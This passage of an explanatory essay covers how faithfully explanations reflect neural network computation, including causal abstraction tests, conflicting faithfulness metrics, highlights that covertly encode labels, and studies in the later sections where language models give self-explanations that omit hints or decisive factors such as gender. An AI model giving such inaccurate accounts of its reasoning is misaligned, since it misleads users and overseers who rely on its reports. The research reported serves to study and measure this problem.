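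Šekrst and Geld point out that the original model answered "Sacramento", so the Dallas result doesn't depend entirely on the replacement model. They conclude that the problem is smaller but still there, because the researchers were manipulating the replacement model's features. The experiment is good evidence that this change to Claude's internal state changes its answer from one capital to another, but weaker evidence that Claude has a distinct part that represents Texas. One of the features that the researchers grouped under "Texas" responds to text about law and government there, which has little to do with finding a capital.

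### When does a simple story match a network?

The general version of the Dallas test is called causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a short algorithm that people can understand is also faithful to the low-level details of a network.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network's internal state, and changing either one has the same effect on the output. The usual change is an interchange intervention: run the network on one input, but replace part of its internal state with what that part would have been on another input. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying networks' internals, compares the result with the same swap in the algorithm. In simplified notation, the two match when

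N(b, Z ← Z(c)) = A(b, V ← V(c))

Here N is the network and A is the algorithm. Both run on input b, and input c supplies the replacement value. V is a variable in A, and Z is the part of N that supposedly does the same job.

For the Dallas sentence, the algorithm looks up the city's state and then the state's capital. The input b is the Dallas sentence, c is the Oakland sentence, and V is the state. On the right-hand side, the algorithm starts with Dallas, but its state is replaced with California, so it returns Sacramento. The explanation passes if the network also returns Sacramento after the corresponding change. The actual experiment differed slightly, because the researchers turned features up and down to chosen strengths instead of copying exact values from the Oakland sentence.

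One success could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The proportion of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the outputs matched for 170 of 200 pairs of cities, the accuracy would be 85 percent. At 100 percent, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm exactly abstracts the network. This provides the kind of graded measure of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, at least when researchers have a candidate algorithm to test.

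### Three formulas that disagree

Most highlights and feature attributions don't come with an algorithm. Researchers usually test them by changing the input and watching the model's score for the output they want to explain. Shanklin and colleagues examine three common ways of doing this.

Two of them apply to highlights. Write s(x) for the score on the full input x, and R for the highlighted part. Then

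Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when only the highlighted part is kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when the highlighted part is deleted, so higher is better.

Infidelity applies to feature attributions. It compares the change in score that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

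Infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

I is a change to the input, and φ is the list of attribution scores. The predicted drop, φ·I, is the sum of each score multiplied by the change to its feature. A lower value of the measure is again better.

It is easy to assume that these are three ways of measuring one thing. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small case to show that they aren't. The input has four features, and the model's score depends on which of them are present:

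| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 20 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |

Suppose one explanation highlights features 2 and 3, and another highlights 3 and 4. The first has a sufficiency of 20 − 7 = 13 and the second 20 − 6 = 14. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so the first is more faithful by this measure. For comprehensiveness, deleting 2 and 3 leaves 1 and 4, which gives 20 − 5 = 15, while deleting 3 and 4 leaves 1 and 2, which gives 20 − 1 = 19. Higher comprehensiveness scores are better, so the second explanation is more faithful by this measure.

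Infidelity favours neither. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so an attribution of exactly those numbers has zero infidelity when the test deletes single features. Its two highest-scoring features are 1 and 2, but highlighting that pair gives the worst result on both of the other measures, with a sufficiency of 19 and a comprehensiveness of 14. Feature 1 contributes a lot to the score when the other three features are present but very little when only feature 2 is.

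Each formula calculates its own quantity exactly, so there is no measurement error here. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, which nobody can judge until the explanation makes a definite claim. A highlight on its own doesn't make one. Suppose a restaurant review calls the staff "lovely" and the food "delicious", and either word would be enough for a positive label. Highlighting "lovely" is right if it means that this word is enough, but wrong if it means that the label depends on it. An attribution is similarly ambiguous, because its numbers might be predictions or just a ranking.

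I find it hard to see how a better formula could settle this, because the highlight really does leave the claim open.

 A developer who says what a highlight is supposed to mean has done more for its faithfulness than one who reports all three scores.

Deleting words can also leave text unlike anything in the model's training data, so a drop in the score could be a reaction to the unfamiliar input. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) therefore require a faithful attribution to predict the effects of interventions that training has prepared the model for. They trained their own model on text with words masked out so that it could handle missing words. Most existing models have not been trained this way.

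All three formulas also use only inputs and scores, so two networks that gave the same score to every possible input would get identical results, however differently they worked inside. These tests can show which words mattered, but not whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

### Too many circuits

Several incompatible explanations can pass tests on the inside of a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either.

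The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behavior on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

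As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

A unique explanation may be unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the system. For example, two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. On this view, the engineer at the housing office can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of the full stop.

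This works as long as the rival explanations agree about what the planned changes would do. An engineer who wants to disable a behavior by removing a circuit needs to know whether another circuit would take over. Finding a circuit that can produce the behavior alone doesn't show this, just as finding the route through Texas didn't rule out the shortcut.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest candidate didn't narrow the explanations to one. They acknowledge that their networks are tiny and that the problem might not carry over to language models, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone.

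### Maps that fit anything

Causal abstraction relies on a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal state, and the definition doesn't limit how complicated this map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without a limit, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs leave the network in different internal states. Roughly, the network then only has to store the input, because a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variables from it.

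They showed that this also happens in practice. Their task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". They mapped language models with random weights, which can't do the task, to an algorithm that can. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent, which by the usual standard means that the untrained models implemented the algorithm perfectly.

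The simplest remedy is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers already use linear ones, which treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and Sutter and colleagues agree that this restriction prevents the trivial matches. But growing evidence suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

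A random network can at least serve as a control, as it did for saliency maps. If the same kind of map fits a random network as well as the trained one, the good fit is evidence about the map rather than the trained network. Sutter and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because the maps needed for a perfect fit became simpler as training progressed. The objection also applies less to the Dallas experiment, because Ameisen and colleagues trained the replacement model to imitate the original model's activity with few features, and did not adjust it to fit a story about state capitals.

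### Millions of connections

Even if there were only one complete causal account, it would be useless to most people because of its size. Lindsey and colleagues write that faithfully describing the model's mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, even a short prompt can produce millions of connections.

The researchers deal with this by pruning the parts that contribute least to the output. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean it accounted for everything. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes reduced the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 nodes reduced the score to 0.58. The diagrams in the published case studies are simpler still.

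Leaving things out doesn't make an explanation false. Geiger and colleagues compare networks to the weather, which forecasters explain with large-scale patterns rather than individual molecules. Unlike with the weather, researchers can measure and change every part of a network exactly, so they can test whether a short explanation is right about the things it does mention, as they did with Texas.

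Someone still has to decide which parts of the computation an explanation should mention. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published diagrams as subjective simplifications, and say they usually leave out the "boring" parts. When the model adds two numbers, many active features represent only that the prompt is about mathematics or make the model more likely to answer with a number. These features are essential to the output, but they don't help explain why the model answered 95 instead of 94. Someone who wanted to know why it answered with a number at all would need the omitted features.

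## How can a causally accurate explanation still mislead its reader?

A developer can build an explanation into a model's computation instead of reconstructing the computation afterwards. The model first marks some words in a text, then bases its answer on those words alone. The unmarked words can't affect this second step because it never receives them. But Jacovi and Goldberg, in the paper that introduced aligned faithfulness, found that the marked words can still mislead readers about how the model reached its answer.

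### Select, then predict

Researchers call these select-predict models, and each one consists of two neural networks. The selector reads the whole text, x, and produces a highlight, h, with a 1 for every word it keeps and a 0 for every word it drops. The predictor receives only the kept words and produces the label:

label = predictor(h ⊙ x), where h = selector(x)

The symbol ⊙ stands for blanking out the words marked 0. Given "The soup was cold but the staff were lovely", the selector might keep "staff" and "lovely", and the predictor would then label the review positive without receiving anything about the soup. Researchers usually accept the highlight as faithful by construction, since it shows the predictor's entire input.

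The two networks usually train together. Training rewards correct labels and penalises long or scattered highlights, but it doesn't measure whether the highlighted words would mean anything to a reader. As an analogy, an assistant might read long job applications and pass the manager one page of each. If the assistant always sends page 1 for strong candidates and page 2 for weak ones, the manager can choose well from the page number alone. The manager saw only that page, but its text wouldn't explain why a candidate succeeded.

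### A code in the highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, meaning that the highlight carries information in a way its readers wouldn't expect. The label might depend on whether the highlight falls near the beginning or the end of the text, or on punctuation, with commas for one label and full stops for another. The predictor might also give one label by default whenever the highlight contains no sign of the others.

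*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, when the labels contain no noise, a selector can encode the label this way by choosing at most one feature of each input. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cite a case from that earlier work in which the explanation of a handwritten digit was one black background pixel. That pixel predicted the digit with more than 90 percent accuracy.

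Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real select-predict models might be doing this by training a separate network to predict a model's decision from the pattern of the highlight alone, a string of ones and zeros without any words. On AGNews, a collection of news stories in four categories, the network was right 35, 41 and 42 percent of the time using patterns from three select-predict methods, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On film reviews, it was right 54 and 69 percent of the time with two of the methods, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On one dataset with three possible answers, it did no better than guessing with the patterns from one method.

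Jacovi and Goldberg take this to show only that nothing prevents the predictor from using the pattern, not that it does. A selector that chose sensible words would also leave a pattern if, say, sports reports tend to give the score in the first sentence. The string of ones and zeros also reveals the story's length, which may differ between categories.

In a second test with a better baseline, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the models' decisions on AGNews from counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words. Predictions based on the full stories were right 41 percent of the time, about as often as the best patterns had been. Predictions based on the highlighted words alone were right 43 to 48 percent of the time, so the selection of words added some information to what the counts from the full stories provided. The increase is small, and again it doesn't show that the predictor relied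 on the added information.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, explain how a predictor could come to rely on such a signal even when the training data contain no misleading patterns. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but early in training the selector happens to include them more often in its highlights of positive ones. A full stop in a highlight then predicts a positive label, and the predictor learns to use it. Because the selector is rewarded when the predictor is correct, it learns to highlight full stops in positive reviews even more often. In an example that Liu and colleagues admit is cherry-picked, the whole highlight for a positive beer review was a single full stop.

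They also trained a selector to keep a random tenth of each beer review and a predictor to label the reviews from these fragments. This predictor was right about 95 percent of the time on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews was right only about 58 percent of the time on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little opinion. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised many of the training fragments.

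In their other, more informative test, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker to pick words from each review that would make the predictor give the wrong label. The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary select-predict model. Some of those successes may not reflect a flaw in the model, because a mixed review contains real opinions on both sides. When they trained the predictor to treat the attacker's picks as uninformative, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50 percent, and the model's highlights overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked.

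### The word that never reached the predictor

In a Trojan explanation, the highlight determines the label, but not in the way it appears to. Jacovi and Goldberg describe another failure, the dominant selector, in which the model makes the real decision before it selects the highlight. They imagine a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model labels it negative and highlights "disappointed".

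Suppose that, in the training data, "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". Suppose too that the selector has learned to pick the words people would mark as reasons. People would rarely mark "Iran", because doing so would look like prejudice. The selector can therefore infer a negative label from "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor can reliably treat "disappointed" as negative, because the selector passes it only after inferring a negative label. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive.

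The highlight is accurate about the predictor, which never received "Iran", but not about the whole system, because changing an unmarked word changes the output. Someone could reasonably object that this is ordinary unfaithfulness, which an engineer can expose by editing one word, and that we don't need a theory about readers to explain what went wrong.

Readers infer from a highlight that the unmarked words had no influence on the selector, though the highlight doesn't state this. An engineer who took the highlight to show only what the predictor received would check it, find it correct and stop. To know that "Iran" is worth editing, the engineer has to know what readers will infer.

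Puli and colleagues give a definition that covers many such cases. A highlight encodes the label if the choice of words gives information about the label beyond what the words themselves give:

P(label | words) ≠ P(label | words, and the selector chose them)

In one example, an input has three parts, *a*, *b* and *c*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label has a 90 percent chance of matching *a* when *c* is 1, and a 90 percent chance of matching *b* when *c* is 0. To explain the label, a selector highlights *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, but never *c* itself. Suppose it highlights *a*, and *a* is 1. Without knowing *c*, the chance that the label is 1 would be 70 percent, the average of 90 percent (if *c* is 1) and 50 percent (if *c* is 0). But the selector highlights *a* only when *c* is 1, so the chance is really 90 percent. The reader sees only *a* and isn't told that *c*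 determined which part mattered.

Puli and colleagues found the same thing in highlights from Llama 3, a language model. They gave it reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another. Some of the reviews ended by telling the reader to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 had to label the writer's opinion of the film and list every word it had based the label on. In more than 70 percent of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied.

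Common tests can miss encoding. Two scores measure how little the remaining words reveal about the label once the highlight is removed, and the selector in the example with a, b and c gets full marks on both. A third score, EVAL-X, measures how well the highlighted words predict the label on their own. An encoding highlight can't get the best possible EVAL-X score, but it can still score higher than a non-encoding one if both have to be short. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built highlights to encode the label, and on film reviews they passed the EVAL-X test with only ten tokens. Puli and colleagues' score adds a penalty for encoding, but it relies on trained models that can estimate the penalty incorrectly.

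### Summary or evidence?

Jacovi and Goldberg trace both failures to the different things a highlight can mean. It can be a summary, like the passages a student marks before knowing the exam question. Readers then assume that someone chose the words before the decision and without regard to it, and that those words contain everything the decision used. A highlight can also be evidence, like the passages a lawyer marks to support a case. Readers then assume that the decision came first and that the marked words support it.

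A select-predict model doesn't guarantee that its highlight is either a summary or evidence for the prediction. The highlight can't be evidence for the official prediction because it comes first. It is a summary only if the selector hasn't already chosen a label, and training encourages the selector to choose one by rewarding correct labels. The model may in effect predict, select and then predict again. Jacovi and Goldberg think the highlight could work as a summary if the selector had no access to the task, but they knew of no model built that way.

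Their standard of aligned faithfulness therefore requires more than causal accuracy, because each step of the model must also behave as readers expect. This requirement applies to other explanations besides highlights. For example, some neural networks consist of named building blocks, and a diagram of the blocks shows exactly how the computation proceeds. If a block named "count" does something other than count, every arrow in the diagram is still correct, but a reader who relies on the name will make bad predictions.

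Developers control the model's computation but have much less control over what readers will assume, so Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that developers should work out those assumptions first and then design the computation to satisfy them. The intent readers expect becomes a requirement for the model itself, and the explanation still has to report what the model did, rather than being rewritten until it sounds right.

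### Deciding first

Their proposal, predict-select-verify, aims to make highlights reliable as evidence:

1. The predictor labels the full text.
2. The selector chooses some words to support that label.
3. The predictor labels those words alone, and the highlight is valid only if the label is the same.

The selector can't determine the label, because the label exists before the selector runs. The highlight is guaranteed to support the decision and to be enough by itself to produce the same label. Accuracy doesn't suffer either. By contrast, in the comparisons that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, select-predict models made up to 199 percent more errors than similar models that read the whole text, although in a few cases they made no more.

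The predictor has to cope with text that is mostly gaps. Madsen and colleagues trained their model on masked text for this reason, and Jacovi and Goldberg trained their predictor on randomly highlighted texts. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal add that without such training, a model's response depends partly on the random numbers it started with, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. In their experiments, including cut-down texts in training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

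A more serious limitation is that a highlight can pass the check and still omit the main cause. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that it needn't include all the evidence the predictor used. For example, suppose a predictor adds up points for each word in a film review and gives a negative label when the total is below zero. In one review, "interesting" is worth +2, "disappointed" −1, "Iran" −3, and every other word 0.

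| Text given to the predictor | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | −2 | Negative |
| "disappointed" alone | −1 | Negative |
| Whole review without "disappointed" | −1 | Negative |
| Whole review with "Hawaii" instead of "Iran" | +1 | Positive |

"Disappointed" passes the check because it produces a negative label by itself. But the review would still have been labeled negative without it, and would have been labeled positive without "Iran". Even with the hidden selector gone, the explanation shows the reader the innocuous "disappointed" and leaves out "Iran", the word the label depended on.

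Whether this misleads readers depends on what they take "evidence" to mean. When a judge cites a witness's testimony, most people assume it influenced the verdict, not just that it would have been enough for one. Jacovi and Goldberg's guarantees cover only the weaker meaning. They reasoned out their list of readers' likely assumptions without asking readers, so their proposal matches expectations that readers may not have.

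### Why this label instead of that one?

Many highlights can pass the check, including the entire text, so the selector needs a way to choose a useful one. Jacovi and Goldberg draw on the point from Miller's survey that people ask why P happened instead of Q, and they use contrastive highlights to answer such questions. The user sees the model's label, names another label they expected, and marks the words they think support it. The predictor then labels those words alone. If it doesn't give the expected label, the user learns that the model doesn't treat those words as sufficient evidence for that label. If it does, the system searches for the smallest addition to those words that restores the model's original label.

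Jacovi and Goldberg tested a model on a news story about a fault in Siemens mobile phones that might hurt the company's profits. The correct category was business, but the model chose science and technology. It chose business when given the story without its headline. Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed its choice to science and technology. An engineer could use that result, perhaps by checking how the training stories used those words.

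The method would also do better on the film review. Suppose a user who expected a positive label marks "Interesting", which scores +2. Adding "disappointed" lowers the total only to +1, but adding "Iran" lowers it to −1, so "Iran" is the smallest addition that restores the negative label.

This result depends on what the user marks. If the user had marked a positive phrase worth only half a point, "disappointed" alone would have restored the negative label, and "Iran" might never have appeared. The Siemens story also had three equally short answers, and a user who saw only one could easily think the other words were harmless.

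### What readers make of it

The argument so far assumes that developers can find out what readers expect. Even readers of the simplest kind of explanation vary, and they don't always accept it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short review sentences with the words shaded red, darker for words that had mattered more to the model. After each sentence, participants rated how important one word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so no real model could have guided their answers.

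The colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should have. But people also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word makes a bigger patch of red. They gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words than to nearly neutral ones, which suggests that they were partly reporting what they would have found important. One participant gave a 3 to the full stop after "Room was amazing", unsure why it would matter even though the AI had coloured it red.

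Schuff and colleagues found the effect of word length again with German sentences, and again with scores from a real attribution method. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it with Wikipedia texts. The effect of positive and negative words is less certain, because it did not recur with the real scores. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length, so better design can correct some misreadings, but it presumably won't convince readers that relying on a full stop is sensible.

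These results make aligned faithfulness harder to apply than to define. No single design satisfies both a reader who takes a highlight as a summary and one who takes it as evidence. Some expectations are also unreasonable. A reader might think that a highlight proves the label is correct, and no developer can build a model that makes this true. Shanklin and colleagues want a justification for attributing any claim to an explanation, and a reader's assumption alone wouldn't be enough.

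### No contradictions so far

In their 2022 follow-up, Jacovi and colleagues require an explanation to leave the reader with a coherent mental model, one that further cases don't contradict, but no longer require it to be faithful. In their example, an image classifier labels a photo of a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is that it detected whiskers. The reader naturally assumes that it detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. If so, it will give the same label to an animal without whiskers standing in similar grass. The explanation is still accurate, because the model's internal state did represent whiskers, but the reader has made a wrong assumption about what caused that representation.

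An explanation can still succeed after the reader finds a contradiction, because the reader can revise their mental model, try more cases and revise it again. Jacovi and colleagues count this whole process as explanation. That seems a more realistic account of how people learn about a machine than expecting a single highlight to convey everything. It also allows for differences between readers, because each person can correct their own misunderstanding. Jacovi and colleagues still want more research on these differences, since prior knowledge affects what people fill in.

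Coherence is a stricter requirement than simulatability, which is how well someone with an explanation can predict the model's outputs on related inputs. A wrong prediction shows that something in the person's mental model is wrong, but not what, and a wrong mental model can still produce correct predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that testing simulatability won't necessarily detect a dominant selector, and the film review shows why. Someone who believes that "disappointed" made the review negative will predict most other reviews correctly, because reviews that contain the word are usually negative.

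Suppose that only one review in 200 would expose the model's reliance on "Iran". A reader who checks 20 random reviews has about a 10 percent chance of finding one, and checking about 600 raises the chance to 95 percent. Until readers find such a review, their mental model of the system remains coherent. An engineer who suspects "Iran" can find the problem with one edit. So a causal account is useful even if coherence is the goal, because people can use it to choose which cases to try.

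Coherence is too weak a standard if readers test an explanation only on the cases they happen to encounter, because those cases are least likely to include the people a rare error affects. But Jacovi and colleagues also allow counterfactual cases, such as the same crash with a clean camera. If readers can edit the input however they like, and engineers can also intervene inside the model, a reader's mental model that stays consistent with all the results will be close to a faithful account of whatever it covers. Jacovi and colleagues don't specify how much searching is enough, and regard that as a question for society or regulators. By their definition, a search that never changes "Iran" to "Hawaii" could still count as sufficient.

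## How far do language models' own explanations depart from their computation?

A reader who suspects that the word "Iran" led a classifier to label a film review negative can edit the review and check whether the label changes. If the classifier is a language model, the reader can also ask it why it chose that label. Its answer, called a self-explanation, will usually sound sensible, but researchers have managed to compare such answers with the model's computation in only a few cases.

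### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Their graph of the computation showed two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

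The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is partly right, since one path did combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph showed a rough estimate where Claude had described carrying a 1. The researchers also traced how Claude produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as when it was given the sum alone, so it had not used a different method this time.

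Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of addition, mostly by people who carry the 1, and Claude learned to write the same explanation by learning to continue such text. No text shows how to add two numbers in a single pass through a network's layers, so Claude had to develop a method during training that produced the right answers. Nothing in this process links the two skills, so Claude would presumably have described carrying the 1 whatever method it had used.

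That account came after the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before it and so might be more faithful. Sometimes it is. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64 for a problem, the researchers found features for taking the square root of 64, the step its chain of thought described. But when it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that they could find no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted number. These few examples show that a chain of thought can be invented, but not how often this happens.

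### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers measure how often models' explanations depart from their computation by adding a cue to the question that they know will influence the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models biasing cues, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in their chains of thought.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a large test of this kind on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, some from early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. According to one hint, a Stanford professor favoured the answer; according to others, the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched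 to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, from 79.4 percent for the stolen answer key to 53.9 percent for the professor's hint and 35.5 percent for the model's own supposed earlier answer.

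These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's second method searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It put the overall rate of acknowledgment at 82.6 percent and the rate for the professor's hint at 97.3 percent. The two methods probably differ because the search accepted any mention of the professor, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model might mention the professor, work through the chemistry, and arrive at the professor's answer. Whether that account is faithful depends on whether a reader would conclude that the chemistry decided the answer.

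Users often see only the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 28.6 percent of final answers, compared with 87.5 percent of chains of thought. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young takes this gap to mean that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. That seems too strong, because the prompt told the models to select an answer and didn't ask what had influenced them, and a short answer leaves out nearly everything. Still, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

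### What mattered and what the model mentioned

Tests that vary the ordinary contents of a question are also useful, because real job applications don't contain planted hints such as a professor's opinion. In the opening example of *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good qualities. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74 percent of the time. Its explanations often cited the candidates' traits, skills and ages, but never their gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70 percent of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

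Matton and colleagues turned this into a general test. A second model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The researchers measure the concept's causal effect by how much the answers shift, then compare it with how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. It is 1 if mentions rise exactly in line with effects, and negative if the model tends to mention the concepts that matter least.

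| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions, so the ranking of the models means little, and the individual cases are more informative. GPT-4o's medical score, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and both GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's incomes, the GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The question was just as ambiguous, so ambiguity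 can't have been the whole reason for their original answers. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the models to decline when a question mentions social identity. If so, models' explanations can omit precautions that most people would approve of, as well as embarrassing reasons.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered a medical question about a 19-year-old cheerleader who had collapsed at practice and was refusing food. Her alert mental state on arrival affected the answer more than any other concept in the question, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect. A doctor who relied on these explanations to check the answer would have started with the less influential factor.

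### Edits that should change the answer

A model can also explain its answer by writing a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that would have led it to answer differently. Anyone can easily check this by giving the new version back to the model.

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to edit texts so that the models' own labels would change. The edits didn't always change the label. When the models were asked to pick out the important words, their choices largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully reflect the models' decisions, a gap that Agarwal and colleagues had described in 2024. Randl and colleagues could get reliable edits by generating many candidates and keeping the ones that worked, though the reliability then comes from checking the candidates rather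 than from the model.

A model can also make the task trivial by changing too much of the text. If it rewrites a glowing restaurant review as a furious one, the label will change, but the reader learns nothing about what the label depended on. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports a trade-off between changing the label and keeping the edit small. The models didn't spontaneously try to predict their own answer to the edited text, and telling them to do so didn't significantly improve the results.

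More recent results are better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that each doubling of a model's size is associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often the model's edits to a text change its own answer. The edits stayed close in meaning to the original text, so the larger models weren't succeeding just by rewriting everything. But even a small edit that works shows only that the change is enough to alter the answer. Adding "I would never go back" to a review might change the model's answer from positive to negative, even though the original said nothing about going back.

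### Measuring the gain in prediction

The tests so far look for wrong explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether explanations are useful for prediction. They argue that tests with hints lose their value as models improve, because better models are no longer swayed by the hints. The models in Young's study still switched to the hinted answer in 20 to 45 percent of trials on average. Two of the newest, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, were the least and most susceptible, respectively.

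To measure simulatability, Mayne and colleagues use another language model as the observer. The observer sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the first model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

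Suppose a model decides whether patients have heart disease, and an observer predicts its decisions about 100 slightly different patients. The observer gets 80 right without the model's explanations and 86 right with them. That is a gain of 6 out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 6/20, or 30 percent. If the explanations had lowered the score to 78, the NSG would be −10 percent. A net gain of 6 could mean that the explanations corrected ten predictions and made four others wrong.

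The division lets us compare easy cases with hard ones. An observer who improves from 60 right answers to 72 gains twice as many points but closes the same 30 percent of the gap.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most came from real records about patients, employees and bank customers, which the researchers put into sentences. The rest were moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. The explanations raised the average accuracy of five observers by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which is an NSG of 11 to 37 percent.

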